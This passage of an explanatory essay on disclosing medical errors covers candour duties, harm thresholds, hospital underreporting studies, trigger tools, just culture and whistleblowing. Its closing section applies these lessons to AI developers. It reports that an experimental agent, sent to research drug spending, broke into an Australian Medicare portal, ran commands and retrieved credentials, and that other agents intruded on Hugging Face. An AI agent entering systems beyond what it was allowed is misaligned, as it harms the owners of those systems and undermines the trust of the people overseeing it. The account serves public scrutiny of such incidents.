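The apology is a weaker requirement, because the regulation defines it as an expression of sorrow or regret about the incident. "I am sorry about what happened" would be enough, as it was for many of Gallagher's doctors. The requirement is this weak because a frightened doctor will more readily give an apology that admits nothing. CQC has told providers that the apology "does not mean accepting liability" and will not affect their indemnity cover, according to Management in Practice, a trade publication. Whether Mrs. Jones learns anything then depends on the account of the facts that comes with the apology.

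### How a threshold moves the excuse

Any duty of this kind needs a threshold, because otherwise nurses would have to arrange a formal meeting and two letters every time a dose of paracetamol was late. But each part of the English definition gives clinicians a new way to make one of the excuses that Banja collected.

When a clinician says that a harm was a complication, the argument turns to whether it was "unexpected". Some respondents to the government's survey pointed out that clinicians might disagree about whether a known but unlikely complication is unexpected. They were also unsure whether the word applied to the treatment, the care or the outcome. CQC tried to settle this in June 2022, according to a notice on *The duty of candour* (CQC, 2021). Under its revised guidance, *Regulation 20* (2022), an incident may not qualify if the treatment went as intended, even if it harmed the patient.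 But known complications can still qualify, and the professionals involved have to judge each case. This is medically sensible and close to Wu's test of what skilled colleagues would think, but it leaves the judgement to people who may have something to lose from disclosure.

"It wasn't all that bad" becomes a dispute about how to grade the harm. For NHS bodies, moderate harm means significant but not permanent harm that requires a moderate increase in treatment. If Mrs. Jones's mother had collapsed, received glucose on her own ward and woken within the hour, one doctor might call the glucose and a few hours of observation ordinary care. Another might point out that she stayed an extra night, which would count as more treatment. Professionals told the Department of Health and Social Care that opinions about moderate harm vary in this way, and that the definition differs from the one staff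 use to report the same incident to the national safety database.

Under the regulation, a death counts only if it relates directly to the incident and not to the natural course of the patient's illness. If the patient had severe heart failure, a doctor may be tempted to argue that "she was going to die anyway", and the regulation's wording allows that argument. One organisation that responded to the survey said staff had trouble separating harm caused by an incident from poor outcomes and existing conditions. The studies of hospital deaths found that even reviewers with no stake in a case disagree about this, so honest mistakes are bound to happen. An overdose that "might" have caused the death should still qualify, but someone has to be willing to record that possibility.

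The threshold varies with the type of provider because officials matched the regulation's harm levels to existing notification systems, to spare providers extra work. As a result, the same incident can trigger the duty in an NHS trust but not in another service, or the other way round. Hospitals have also added their own categories. In *Updated guidance on meeting the duty of candour*, the law firm Capsticks warned them to make sure staff treat moderate harm as a candour case even when it falls short of what the hospital calls a "Serious Incident".

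Staff do grade incidents wrongly, though nobody knows how often they do it deliberately. One organisation wrote that staff "very often" put incidents in the wrong category and that its candour lead and safety team had to correct them, which is encouraging in that someone was checking. More seriously, some patients and relatives alleged that staff had falsified notes or denied that an incident had occurred. One relative complained that providers deny everything until they find out whether the family has evidence. These are allegations from people who felt wronged, but they fit what doctors told Gallagher about errors that patients could not see.

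An excuse based on the definition is harder to challenge than the older excuses. A family that receives no letter does not know that anyone graded the incident, so it cannot appeal the grade. The decision also has no review date, whereas an unfinished investigation might. The person who decides can feel law-abiding, because they applied the rule and found that it did not require disclosure.

A doctor who is right that an incident "isn't a notifiable safety incident" still owes the patient an explanation. The meeting and the letters aren't required for an incident below the threshold, but the general duty to be open still applies, and so do the professional duties of the doctors and nurses involved.

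Many respondents wanted to change which incidents the duty covers. Some would have dropped the requirement that an incident meet all three criteria, and others would have added near misses, misdiagnoses, lost records or cover-ups. A lower threshold would cover more patients, but it would also create new borderline cases just below it, so changing who grades incidents seems at least as important.

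### Pennsylvania and Scotland

A Pennsylvania law of 2002, passed twelve years before England's, requires a hospital to send the patient a written disclosure within seven days of a "serious event" or of discovering one. A serious event results in death, or in an unanticipated injury that requires additional health care. The letter does not count as an admission of liability. A hospital that fails to send it can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, and the law protects staff who report events from retaliation.

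The fixed deadline is an advantage over "as soon as reasonably practicable". The low bar for harm is also an advantage, because the glucose infusion would arguably meet it. But the law requires only a letter, not a conversation, and a letter from a hospital's lawyers may be an unhelpful way for someone to learn that their mother received ten times the right dose. The word "unanticipated" also causes the same problem as "unexpected" does in England, because surgeons could argue that they had anticipated any injury listed on the consent form. Hospitals interpreted the definitions so differently that state agencies issued joint guidance on them in 2014, more than a decade after the law passed.

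Under Scotland's duty, which began in 2018, the health professional who judges whether an incident caused the harm must be someone who was not involved in it. This takes the decision away from the doctor who ordered the insulin, though it would not make the judgement reliable. Scottish organisations must also publish a yearly report on how many times they applied the duty and what they changed afterwards.

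Those reports are the closest that any of the three systems routinely comes to producing evaluation data, but they don't show how many qualifying incidents were left out. A health board that reports 20 candour incidents may have had only 20 and disclosed them all, or it may have had 200 and graded 180 of them as something else. A board that starts reporting more honestly will also appear less safe. To measure compliance, somebody outside the team would have to search patients' records for qualifying incidents and then check how many of the families were told.

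### Do English hospitals comply?

The government's review didn't do that either. It invited anyone to answer its questions in spring 2024 and received 261 responses. The table gives the share of each group that agreed with five statements.

| Statement | Health or care professionals | Organisations | Patients or service users | Family members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providers comply correctly with the duty | 39% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
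| Providers categorise and record incidents correctly | 31% | 30% | 3% | 7% |
| The harm thresholds are clear or well understood | 25% | 28% | 10% | 11% |
| Providers engage meaningfully and compassionately | 38% | 33% | 4% | 3% |
| Monitoring systems and senior accountability are adequate | 38% | 30% | 10% | 0% |

These percentages are very weak evidence of how often hospitals break the rule. Only 48 patients or service users replied, so 4 percent is about two people, and those with a grievance had the most reason to reply. While the survey was open, the Infected Blood Inquiry published its damning report on how the NHS had given patients contaminated blood. Many respondents also seemed to confuse the organisation's duty with the professional duty of each doctor or nurse. The department warned against generalising from the results.

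The professionals' answers are more informative, because they had less reason to describe compliance as poor. More of them thought that providers complied (39 percent) than thought they didn't (26 percent), a better result than the headline figure suggests. But just a quarter found the harm thresholds clear. If the people who have to apply a definition can't agree on what it means, some patients won't be told they were harmed, even in hospitals that want to comply.

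Respondents had seen little sign of enforcement, and 52 percent thought that CQC had not regulated the duty adequately. CQC can issue warnings and fines, impose conditions, cancel a provider's registration, and prosecute without giving a warning first, but the penalties have been small. In September 2020 a court fined University Hospitals Plymouth £1,600 for breaking the duty, out of a maximum of £2,500, according to Capsticks. This was the first prosecution of its kind, and it followed the death of a 91-year-old woman after an endoscopy (an examination with a camera on a tube) tore her gullet.

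A fine of that size can embarrass a hospital, but it is too small to make telling patients the cheaper choice. The Massachusetts hospitals typically paid far more than that to compensate a patient, so an English trust that thought only about money would do better to stay silent and risk the fine. Cancelling the trust's registration would hurt it far more, but CQC cannot reasonably do that over a missing letter, because closing a hospital would harm the patients who depend on it. Some professionals had never heard of any enforcement apart from a few articles online, and sanctions cannot deter staff who don't know about them.

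### Box-ticking, or a reason to speak?

Critics say that a legal duty turns an honest conversation into paperwork, and the survey offers plenty of support for this. Patients received template letters with wording that felt impersonal. Staff sometimes gave the spoken apology but forgot the written one. One professional described monitoring compliance as "a whole industry in itself", and others said there was no time for it. One organisation said the duty should have been a compassionate response but had become a confusing process.

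The form can even increase the fear it was meant to overcome. One professional wrote that some colleagues felt they were "declaring their own guilt" by filling it in, although managers had told them otherwise. They passed it around until the deadline had gone. Without the form, they might have found it easier to talk to the family. Some patients said they had not wanted the process at all, because it brought back traumatic memories.

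This is a serious complaint about how hospitals carry out the duty, but it is weaker as an argument against having one. Before 2014, hospitals did not usually offer a good conversation in place of a bad letter. If Mrs. Jones learns from a template letter that her mother received the wrong dose of insulin, she can act on it, however cold the wording. The most damaging letters appear to satisfy the rule but leave out the facts, for example by expressing regret for "an incident relating to medication". Regulation 20 forbids this because it requires a true account of what the hospital knows, but an inspector who checks only whether a letter exists would not notice.

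Another argument for the duty, apart from its effect on the quality of letters, is that it supports staff who want to be open. Respondents described such staff and managers who would not support them. A relative accused leaders of wrongly telling staff that disclosure would be an admission of liability. Under a legal duty, a nurse who wants to tell the family can quote the regulation and ask her manager to obey the law, instead of having to ask for a favour. Staff in Massachusetts could use the flow charts in a similar way when they had to say why a case belonged in the programme.

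How often this works is unknown, because surveys don't record the cases where a manager gives way. Some respondents doubted it, fearing that nobody would protect them if the hospital came to see them as whistleblowers. A junior nurse who is right about the law may still dread her next shift. The duty falls on the organisation, so the manager who tells her to keep quiet risks little personally.

### What the Hillsborough Law would add for individuals

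The government has since begun to address that gap. The Infected Blood Inquiry recommended that the duty cover NHS leaders as individuals, and in November 2024 ministers began consulting on a professional duty of candour for NHS managers. The broader Public Office (Accountability) Bill would apply to officials of every kind. People call it the Hillsborough Law after the Sheffield football stadium where a crush killed 97 Liverpool supporters in 1989, and where police covered up their mistakes and blamed the crowd.

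The House of Commons approved the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026, and Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, expected the House of Lords to approve it within weeks. But the bill was still in the Lords on 26 November, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill* (2026). The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the July version. The Lords had a newer text by 21 October, so some details may differ.

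Under the July text, public bodies and the people who work for them, including NHS staff, would have to be frank with public inquiries and inquests. They would have to come forward if they knew they held relevant information. Once the person leading the investigation directed them to help, they would have to point out what mattered most and correct any errors, without favouring their own position. Anyone who failed to comply in order to obstruct the investigation could go to prison for up to two years, and for some failures recklessness would be enough. A chief executive would also have to take all reasonable steps to make the organisation comply.

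Under the bill, a trust that withheld a consultant's critical report from a coroner, as happened at Stafford, would risk a criminal case against its managers rather than a £1,600 fine. The bill would also give bereaved families, whatever their income, free legal help at any inquest in which a public body has a formal interest, so that someone on their side could ask for such a report.

The bill would do less for conversations on the ward. It creates an offence of misleading the public, but the Ministry of Justice explains that this does not cover individual exchanges such as an NHS doctor advising a patient. A chief executive who told staff to lie to the press about a major incident could be guilty of the offence, but a doctor who told Mrs. Jones that her mother's heart had simply failed would not be. The provision that comes closest to covering that doctor requires every public body to adopt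 a code of ethics. The code would have to state that staff are expected to be candid, set out the disciplinary consequences for those who are not, and explain how to report a colleague or blow the whistle.

Ministers intend to extend the duty to more investigations, including those into serious healthcare incidents and major reviews of maternity care, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*. That would cover many more hospital errors than inquests do, but somebody still has to start the investigation. A coroner must investigate a death if they suspect that it was unnatural or that its cause is unknown. A coroner who is told only that an elderly woman with a weak heart has died may suspect neither.

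## Which systems find the errors that staff do not report?

A legal duty to tell patients about harm from their care works only if someone in the hospital notices the harm and is willing to record it. Investigators can measure how often this happens by searching patients' records for harm and then asking each hospital whether it already knew. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has done this twice, and both times hospitals had missed much of the harm.

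### How much harm hospitals miss

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. All had Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Nurses and a medical coder screened the records for signs of harm, and doctors examined the 420 flagged cases. They found 302 harmful events. Of these, 128 were serious, for example because they lengthened a hospital stay or caused permanent injury or death. The other 174 needed treatment but did no lasting damage.

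HHS OIG then described each event to the hospital where it happened and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and staff had reported 40 of them, or 14 percent. Staff were no more likely to report serious events. They had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding caused by blood-thinning drugs. All 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system. Some may have lost reports in the two years before HHS OIG asked, or withheld them for fear of lawsuits, so the true share could be somewhat higher.

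HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, repeated the exercise with 770 patients discharged in October 2018. Reviewers found 299 harmful events, and hospitals responded about 266 of them. Hospitals had missed 49 percent, compared with 86 percent ten years earlier. HHS OIG couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16 percent, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Hospitals had therefore definitely captured only about 35 percent.

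The second study counted events captured by other surveillance systems as well as by incident reports. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals flagged 54 percent of the captured events by reviewing records and 40 percent through real-time monitoring of patients. The apparent large improvement may therefore mean that hospitals have become better at detecting harm, without their staff becoming much more willing to report it.

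Not all missed harm came from errors. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion memo, notes that better care could have prevented 43 percent of the harm events from 2018. In the SafeCare study, described by the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, researchers reviewed 2,800 records from 2018 and found adverse events in 23.6 percent of admissions. That is close to HHS OIG's figure of 25 percent of patients, but the researchers judged only 23 percent of the events preventable. The two studies covered different patients, and reviewers also tend to disagree about preventability.

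Hospitals also failed to disclose harm they had noticed. Federal programmes or state rules required them to send outside reports on 15 of the 94 events captured in their own systems, and they reported five. Fifteen events is a small sample. One event that should have been reported to a state was a death after a five-day delay in surgery for dying bowel tissue, and the hospital couldn't confirm to HHS OIG whether anyone had reported it. Staff at another hospital did not report a bowel infection because they thought the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission. Patients heard about roughly a third of the harm events, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*.

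### The reasons hospitals gave

HHS OIG asked hospitals to explain each event they had missed. The table lists their main answers beside the excuses clinicians give for not telling patients. The 2012 percentages are shares of all harm events, but the 2025 percentages, as TechTarget reports them, are shares of missed events only.

| Reason for not reporting | 2012 | 2025 | Similar excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
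| No perceptible error | 12% | – | "I don't know that this really was an error" |
| Expected outcome, known complication or side effect | 12% | 46% | "It was a complication" |
| Little harm, or staff put it right | 11% | – | "It wasn't all that bad" |
| Hard to tell from the patient's illness | – | 20% | "The illness caused it" |
| Not on the hospital's list, or not standard practice | 9% | 16% | "It falls outside the definition" |
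| Happens often | 8% | – | None |
| Appeared after the patient went home | 5% | 4% | None |
| Staff would normally report it, or the system should have caught it | 25% | 8% | None given |

Most of these reasons would be familiar to Banja, but some may be misunderstandings. Staff often treated the incident form as a form for errors, even though administrators said they wanted reports of any harm. In the first study, HHS OIG interviewed administrators at 34 hospitals, and none of the hospitals had a list of events that staff had to report. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. Hospitals train staff to report falls, and a fall happens at a definite moment, whereas an infection develops over days and a busy ward may have many of them.

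*Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, from Becker's Hospital Review, mentions several hospitals whose own policies required staff to record harm only if it led to serious injury or death.

Fear doesn't appear in the table. That is weak evidence that fear was absent, because the 2012 answers came from administrators explaining other people's silence, and a nurse afraid of losing her job would probably not have told them. Fear could account for some of the 25 percent of events that staff would normally have reported, though the administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would file the report. If staff had reported all of these events, the capture rate in the first study would have risen from 14 to 38 percent, and most of the harm would still have gone unreported.

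The same reasons can stop a hospital from investigating an event after someone has reported it. HHS OIG could tell whether the hospital had investigated for 48 of the events captured in 2018, and hospitals had investigated only 17 of those. According to HHS OIG, as quoted by Fierce Healthcare, the reasons for not investigating included that the harm was a known complication or that nobody could have prevented it. But a hospital probably can't be sure that nobody could have prevented the harm unless it investigates.

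### Searching records for clues

A trigger tool is a list of clues in a patient's record that suggest harm. *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events* (Griffin and Resar, 2009) describes the best-known version. The hospital takes a random sample of discharged patients' records. Two reviewers, usually nurses or pharmacists, each spend no more than 20 minutes on each record. They look for some fifty triggers rather than reading the whole record. One trigger is a blood test showing that a patient's blood is dangerously slow to clot.

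In the record of Mrs. Jones's mother, the reviewers would find a cardiac arrest, a move to intensive care and, if anyone had measured it, very low blood sugar. None of these triggers proves that care harmed her, so the reviewers read the notes around each one and decide whether care caused harm. They then compare their conclusions, and a doctor settles the number of harmful events and the severity of each. The hospital can then calculate the number of adverse events per 1,000 patient days or per 100 admissions, and the percentage of admissions with at least one.

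The method doesn't require the doctor who ordered the insulin to speak up. It also avoids the argument about complications, because reviewers are told not to judge at this stage whether the harm was preventable. The nurses in HHS OIG's first study used a modified version of this tool. The study's reviewers found 302 events, while staff had reported 40, which is good evidence that record searches find harm that reporting systems miss.

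Record searches have limits too. AHRQ PSNet's *Triggers and Trigger Tools* repeats the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's warning that its trigger tool can't identify every source of harm, or its cause. The tool leaves out near misses and errors of omission, so it might not count the death after the five-day wait for surgery. A doctor can also defeat it by leaving the relevant facts out of the notes. PSNet also warns that different ways of measuring harm produce dramatically different rates, so a hospital should compare its figures only with others obtained in the same way.

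A random sample is also meant to measure how often harm happens, not to find every person who suffered it. If a hospital discharges 1,000 patients a month and reviews 20 of their records, each record has a one in 50 chance of being reviewed. An automatic alert for every dangerously low blood sugar would be more useful for Mrs. Jones, but someone would still have to decide to tell her what it had found.

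### Why more reports can be good news

Suppose a hospital harms 200 patients in one year and staff report 14 percent of the events, or 28. The next year it harms 150 patients, but staff have become more open and report 40 percent, or 60. Reports have more than doubled although harm has fallen by a quarter. A journalist who saw only the reports would conclude that the hospital had become more dangerous.

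A low number of incident reports can mean that people are failing to report serious events. If a manager promises a bonus to the ward with the fewest incidents, the number of reports will probably fall whether or not care improves. A September 2025 study included in *Adverse Events*, HHS OIG's list of its work on patient harm, found that nursing homes had failed to report 43 percent of falls that caused major injuries and put residents in hospital.

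Ten of the 34 administrators HHS OIG interviewed for its first study said their data could be hard to interpret, for instance because more reports of one type of event might mean more events or better reporting. Michigan's sixfold rise in incident reports after its disclosure programme began is hard to interpret for the same reason.

The kinds of event that staff report can help a little in explaining why reports have risen. According to Patient Safety Learning's *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, staff report only 10 to 20 percent of errors, and 90 to 95 percent of those they report cause no harm. If reports of harmless errors rise sharply while the most serious harm stays level, staff have probably become more open. But serious harm may also go unreported, as HHS OIG found. In Pennsylvania, which requires reports to the state, total reports and serious events both rose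 in 2025, while events with the gravest harm fell. Reports alone can't show whether the state's hospitals became safer.

To know whether it is getting safer, a hospital needs a second measure that doesn't depend on staff reports, such as a record review done the same way each year. Reports are more useful for explaining what went wrong. The administrators in HHS OIG's first study valued them mainly because staff who had been present could describe the circumstances. A reviewer might learn from the chart that Mrs. Jones's mother received 100 units, but only the nurse could say that the handwriting looked like 100 and that the ward was two people short.

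### Confidential reporting with legal privilege

Congress tried to encourage hospitals to report errors with the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which created patient safety organizations to receive confidential reports and advise on preventing further harm. The act protects only material that a hospital prepares for such an organization and sends to it. With few exceptions, lawyers can't obtain this material, and nobody can use it to discipline the clinician. The act doesn't protect the medical record, even if the hospital sends the organization a copy.

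HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations* (2019) reports survey responses from 474 hospitals, 59 percent of which worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 97 percent found it valuable and 80 percent thought its feedback had helped prevent later events. One hospital learned from its organization that a medical device had a fault, found the device on site and resolved the problem. Some organizations also hold "safe tables", confidential meetings where staff from different hospitals discuss what went wrong. According to one organization, hospitals that hesitate to submit written reports "will talk in a protected environment".

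These opinions come from satisfied customers and don't show that patients suffered less harm. HHS OIG found harm among 27 percent of the Medicare patients it reviewed in 2008, before the organizations had got going, and 25 percent in 2018. Most hospitals in the later study said they worked with one of these organizations, yet hospitals still missed half of the harm. That isn't surprising, because a promise of confidentiality can't persuade staff to report an event they don't recognise as harm.

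Many hospitals don't trust the promise either. Nearly three-quarters of those that had not joined an organization gave uncertainty about legal protection as one reason. State courts have added to the doubt. In 2014 the Kentucky Supreme Court held that the act did not protect reports that hospitals had written to comply with state law, and Florida's highest court reached a similar conclusion in 2017. The US Supreme Court declined to review either case.

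The act was also supposed to let hospitals learn from each other through a national network of databases. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that only three of 44 organizations that worked with hospitals had sent data to the network in 2022. The network received 200,110 reports that year, while one organization told HHS OIG that it collected 500,000. Submitting data takes work and brings the organizations little in return. Some hospitals also fear that other federal agencies will see their reports and punish them, although the network is supposed to receive only anonymous data.

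### Just culture

Legal privilege may keep a nurse's report out of a courtroom, but she may be more worried about her manager. A just culture is meant to address that fear by protecting people from punishment for honest errors, but not for reckless conduct or knowing violations. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who popularised the idea in American hospitals, said managers should console someone who makes a simple slip, coach someone who has drifted into a risky habit, and discipline someone who consciously ignores a serious risk.

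Banja distinguishes an error, which nobody intends, from a violation, in which someone knowingly breaks a rule. In one of his cases, a nurse forgot to reset the flow meter on a dying woman's drip, which was an error. In another, a surgeon closed a wound without waiting for the X-ray that hospital policy required. Assuming the surgeon knew the policy, this was a violation, even though the patient did well. A manager who looked only at outcomes would punish the nurse and not the surgeon.

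The line is harder to apply when everyone on a ward breaks the same rule. Banja has warned that violations can come to seem normal when people repeat them and nothing goes wrong. For example, a hospital may require two nurses to check every insulin dose, but night shifts rarely have a second nurse, so nurses sign for each other. The nurse who gives 100 units has then made an error and knowingly broken a rule. If the hospital punishes every knowing violation, she has a strong reason to hide the missing check, which is the fact the hospital most needs to learn. If it excuses any common violation, nurses will soon sign for the check without doing it. Marx's middle category helps because it lets a manager both tell the nurse to stop and find out why the shift was short of staff.

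Hiding an error afterwards is a simpler case, because a nurse who alters the insulin chart to hide an overdose knows what she is doing. A hospital can therefore forgive the overdose and still punish the concealment, much as the senior surgeons Bosk studied did with their trainees. This gives staff a clear reason to report errors early, provided they believe the hospital will forgive them.

It is unclear how much such a policy increases reporting by staff. In HHS OIG's 2019 survey, 95 percent of hospitals that worked with a patient safety organization said it had helped improve their culture of safety, which includes being able to report errors without fear of a reprimand. But this figure reflects managers' opinions of their own workplaces. The reasons in the table also suggest a limit, because a nurse who thinks an infection is an ordinary complication won't report it even if she doesn't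 fear a reprimand.

### Independent investigators and whistleblowers

A hospital that investigates itself may protect its managers even if it treats its nurses fairly. England has given some investigations to an outside body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). It began work in October 2023, replacing an earlier branch that had fewer legal powers. Its investigators can enter premises, demand documents and require people to answer questions. They look for causes without assigning blame, and publish their findings and recommendations. Organizations that receive recommendations must respond but don't have to carry them out.

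The law restricts the disclosure of what witnesses tell the investigators, a protection often called a "safe space". There are exceptions, such as when patients face a serious and continuing risk, and the High Court can order disclosure. With this protection, the nurse could describe the missing second check fairly freely, and the published findings could explain, without quoting her, how the missing check let the wrong dose through.

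HSSIB takes on only a small number of investigations, which it chooses for what they might teach the whole health service. It would probably not investigate a single insulin overdose unless similar overdoses were happening elsewhere. It also can't find unreported errors across the country, because it must learn of a problem before it can investigate. In July 2025, Penny Dash's review for the government recommended moving HSSIB's functions into CQC. The move might make HSSIB's recommendations harder to ignore, but witnesses may be less frank with investigators whose colleagues can prosecute the hospital.

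Often only someone inside a hospital can expose a pattern that managers would prefer to ignore. In the early 1990s Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist in Bristol, collected figures on children's deaths after heart surgery and tried for years to get colleagues to act on them. A public inquiry later estimated that 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery in Bristol between 1991 and 1995 than would have been expected elsewhere.

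British law has protected whistleblowers since 1998, but mostly after their employers have punished them. A nurse who is dismissed for raising a safety concern can bring a claim to an employment tribunal, where she may win compensation but not necessarily her old job. In 2015 Robert Francis, who had led the Stafford inquiry, recommended Freedom to Speak Up guardians, who could help staff earlier. Every NHS trust now has one. Staff can take a concern to the guardian if they don't trust their manager with it. The guardian can pass it to the chief executive without naming the person who raised it, and can check whether anyone has treated that person badly since.

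Most guardians work for the trust whose managers they may have to challenge, and they can't order it to do anything. A rise in the number of concerns they hear is as ambiguous as a rise in incident reports, since staff may trust the guardian more or have more to complain about. The Dash review also recommended closing the national office that supports guardians. Still, whistleblowers can reveal things that no record search will find. If someone rewrote the insulin chart to show 10 units, a reviewer would see a correct dose, but a nurse who had watched it happen would know the chart was false.

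### Does secrecy keep patients uninformed?

Supporters of privilege argue that a patient loses nothing when a hospital withholds a confidential report, because nobody would have written it without confidentiality. If the nurse would otherwise have said nothing about the handwriting, confidentiality produces a report that helps the next patient. But if the hospital would have investigated the death anyway, privilege denies Mrs. Jones evidence she could have used.

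The courts and the federal government have tried to separate these two situations. In 2016 the Kentucky Supreme Court decided that the act protected documents that a hospital had produced solely for its patient safety organization. Under federal guidance issued the same year, information prepared for other purposes is not protected. The rule is reasonable, but it gives hospitals a reason to decide in advance that they are writing everything for the organization.

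Experts at one patient advocacy group told HHS OIG that hospitals may already be sending reports to patient safety organizations solely to keep them from families. HHS OIG did not establish whether the allegation was true, but said that such conduct would go against the law's purpose. A family would have little chance of discovering that a hospital had done this.

Patients have also had little part in the organizations' work. The 2005 act gives them no role, and most of the five organizations that HHS OIG interviewed didn't accept reports from them, partly because it was unclear whether privilege would cover them. Yet a daughter at the bedside may notice that her mother is sweating and confused an hour before any nurse does. HHS OIG recommended that AHRQ promote ways to involve patients and families, and *The Patient Safety Organization Program*, the page where it tracks its recommendations,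 lists this one as implemented in March 2026.

Much of the dispute comes from confusing the facts of an event with the staff's account of it. The dose is in the medical record, which the act doesn't protect, so Mrs. Jones can ask for it, but she won't know to ask unless someone tells her the dose was wrong. The hospital can keep the nurse's statement confidential, but the privilege doesn't stop it from telling Mrs. Jones that her mother received 100 units instead of 10, that a second nurse should have checked the dose, and what the hospital has changed since.

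## Which of these excuses have AI developers used, and which could they use?

In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, searched old records, much as reviewers do to find unreported harm in hospitals, and discovered that one of its agents had entered an Australian government website without permission in June. OpenAI told the agency responsible for the site four weeks later, and has since said that it wanted more facts first. Google said it did not publicise intrusions by its Gemini model because it did not count them as misalignment, the industry's word for a model acting in ways that people did not intend.

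Banja's doctors gave versions of both reasons. In the main incidents of 2026, these are the two reasons a developer has openly given for staying silent. Companies have also made statements that resemble the other medical excuses, but they made them while disclosing an incident. A company that tells a victim "an outside firm set up the test wrongly" may simply be giving a true explanation.

### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

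The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. During training and testing, OpenAI asked the agent to research how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's later statement, in which OpenAI says the agent should have used published statistics but had trouble finding them.

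Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then got into a statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, read internal files and wrote some new ones. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records. This happened at about 4 or 5 am on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in the United States, so some accounts give the earlier date.

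Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia noticed the Medicare intrusion at the time. In July, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI began searching its old training and test runs for more victims. Its security team had recorded the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI sent Services Australia a five-paragraph email at an address meant for cybersecurity tip-offs from the public, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian and others.

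The government was responsible for some of the delay. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day and first saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September. Its staff confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. Bot Mutiny reports that they did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A call to a senior official might have saved most of that time.

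Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that the company took "way too long" to give notice and that the way it did so was also unacceptable. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said that Altman had not mentioned the breach when the two met earlier in September. Altman may not have known about it then.

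OpenAI's agents had also collected data from three other Australian bodies. OpenAI told the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised for both the intrusions and its response.

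### "We wanted to understand more of the facts"

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October that the company should have informed the affected organisations much sooner (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026). He said it had not done so because "we wanted to understand more of the facts", and that it had since learned it is "better to inform even with partial information".

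Kwon's first reason is the one the doctors Banja describes give when they say it is too early to talk to the family. It has some merit. OpenAI's investigators had to work out which of the pages an agent had visited were public, and a company that reported every odd request as a break-in would waste a lot of other people's time. The material that the agents downloaded from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare does appear to have been public. Miller and colleagues' interviewees, asked about errors at other hospitals, also disagreed about whether to speak before anyone knew whether there had been an error.

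But three questions help tell a sound reason for delay from an excuse: whether it comes with a date, who judges it, and whether it rules out even a brief notice. OpenAI's reason does badly on all three. OpenAI aimed to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, and an investigation can always go on longer. OpenAI alone decided whether it knew enough. It could also have sent a brief notice in August, saying that one of its agents had entered the Medicare portal in June, that OpenAI did not yet know everything the agent had done, and that it would write again within a week. Kwon now thinks OpenAI should have sent something like this.

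Kwon also agreed that nobody might have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. This makes the delay more serious, because Services Australia had no other way to learn that its portal had a flaw. But it also counts in OpenAI's favour, because OpenAI searched for intrusions that nobody had complained about and reported them to the victims, while doctors in Gallagher's survey were less likely to mention an error that the patient would probably miss. By early October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving misaligned agents.

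The extra weeks did not make the first notice reliable. OpenAI wrote in the email of 10 September that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed "patient-level records, personal information or credentials". (Credentials are passwords, keys and other proofs of identity used to get into a system.) OpenAI's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved from Services Australia. On an ordinary reading, the two accounts conflict.

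There are at least two innocent explanations. OpenAI's investigators may have found the credentials after sending the email. Or the email may have referred to people's login details and the later statement to keys that the system itself used. The second is plausible because OpenAI admitted in the email that the model had read program settings, where software often keeps such keys. Whichever is right, the difference matters because an agency that thinks nobody took its credentials has less reason to change them. A developer that sends an early notice should mark which points it is still checking and point out any later corrections.

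### What faster notice looks like

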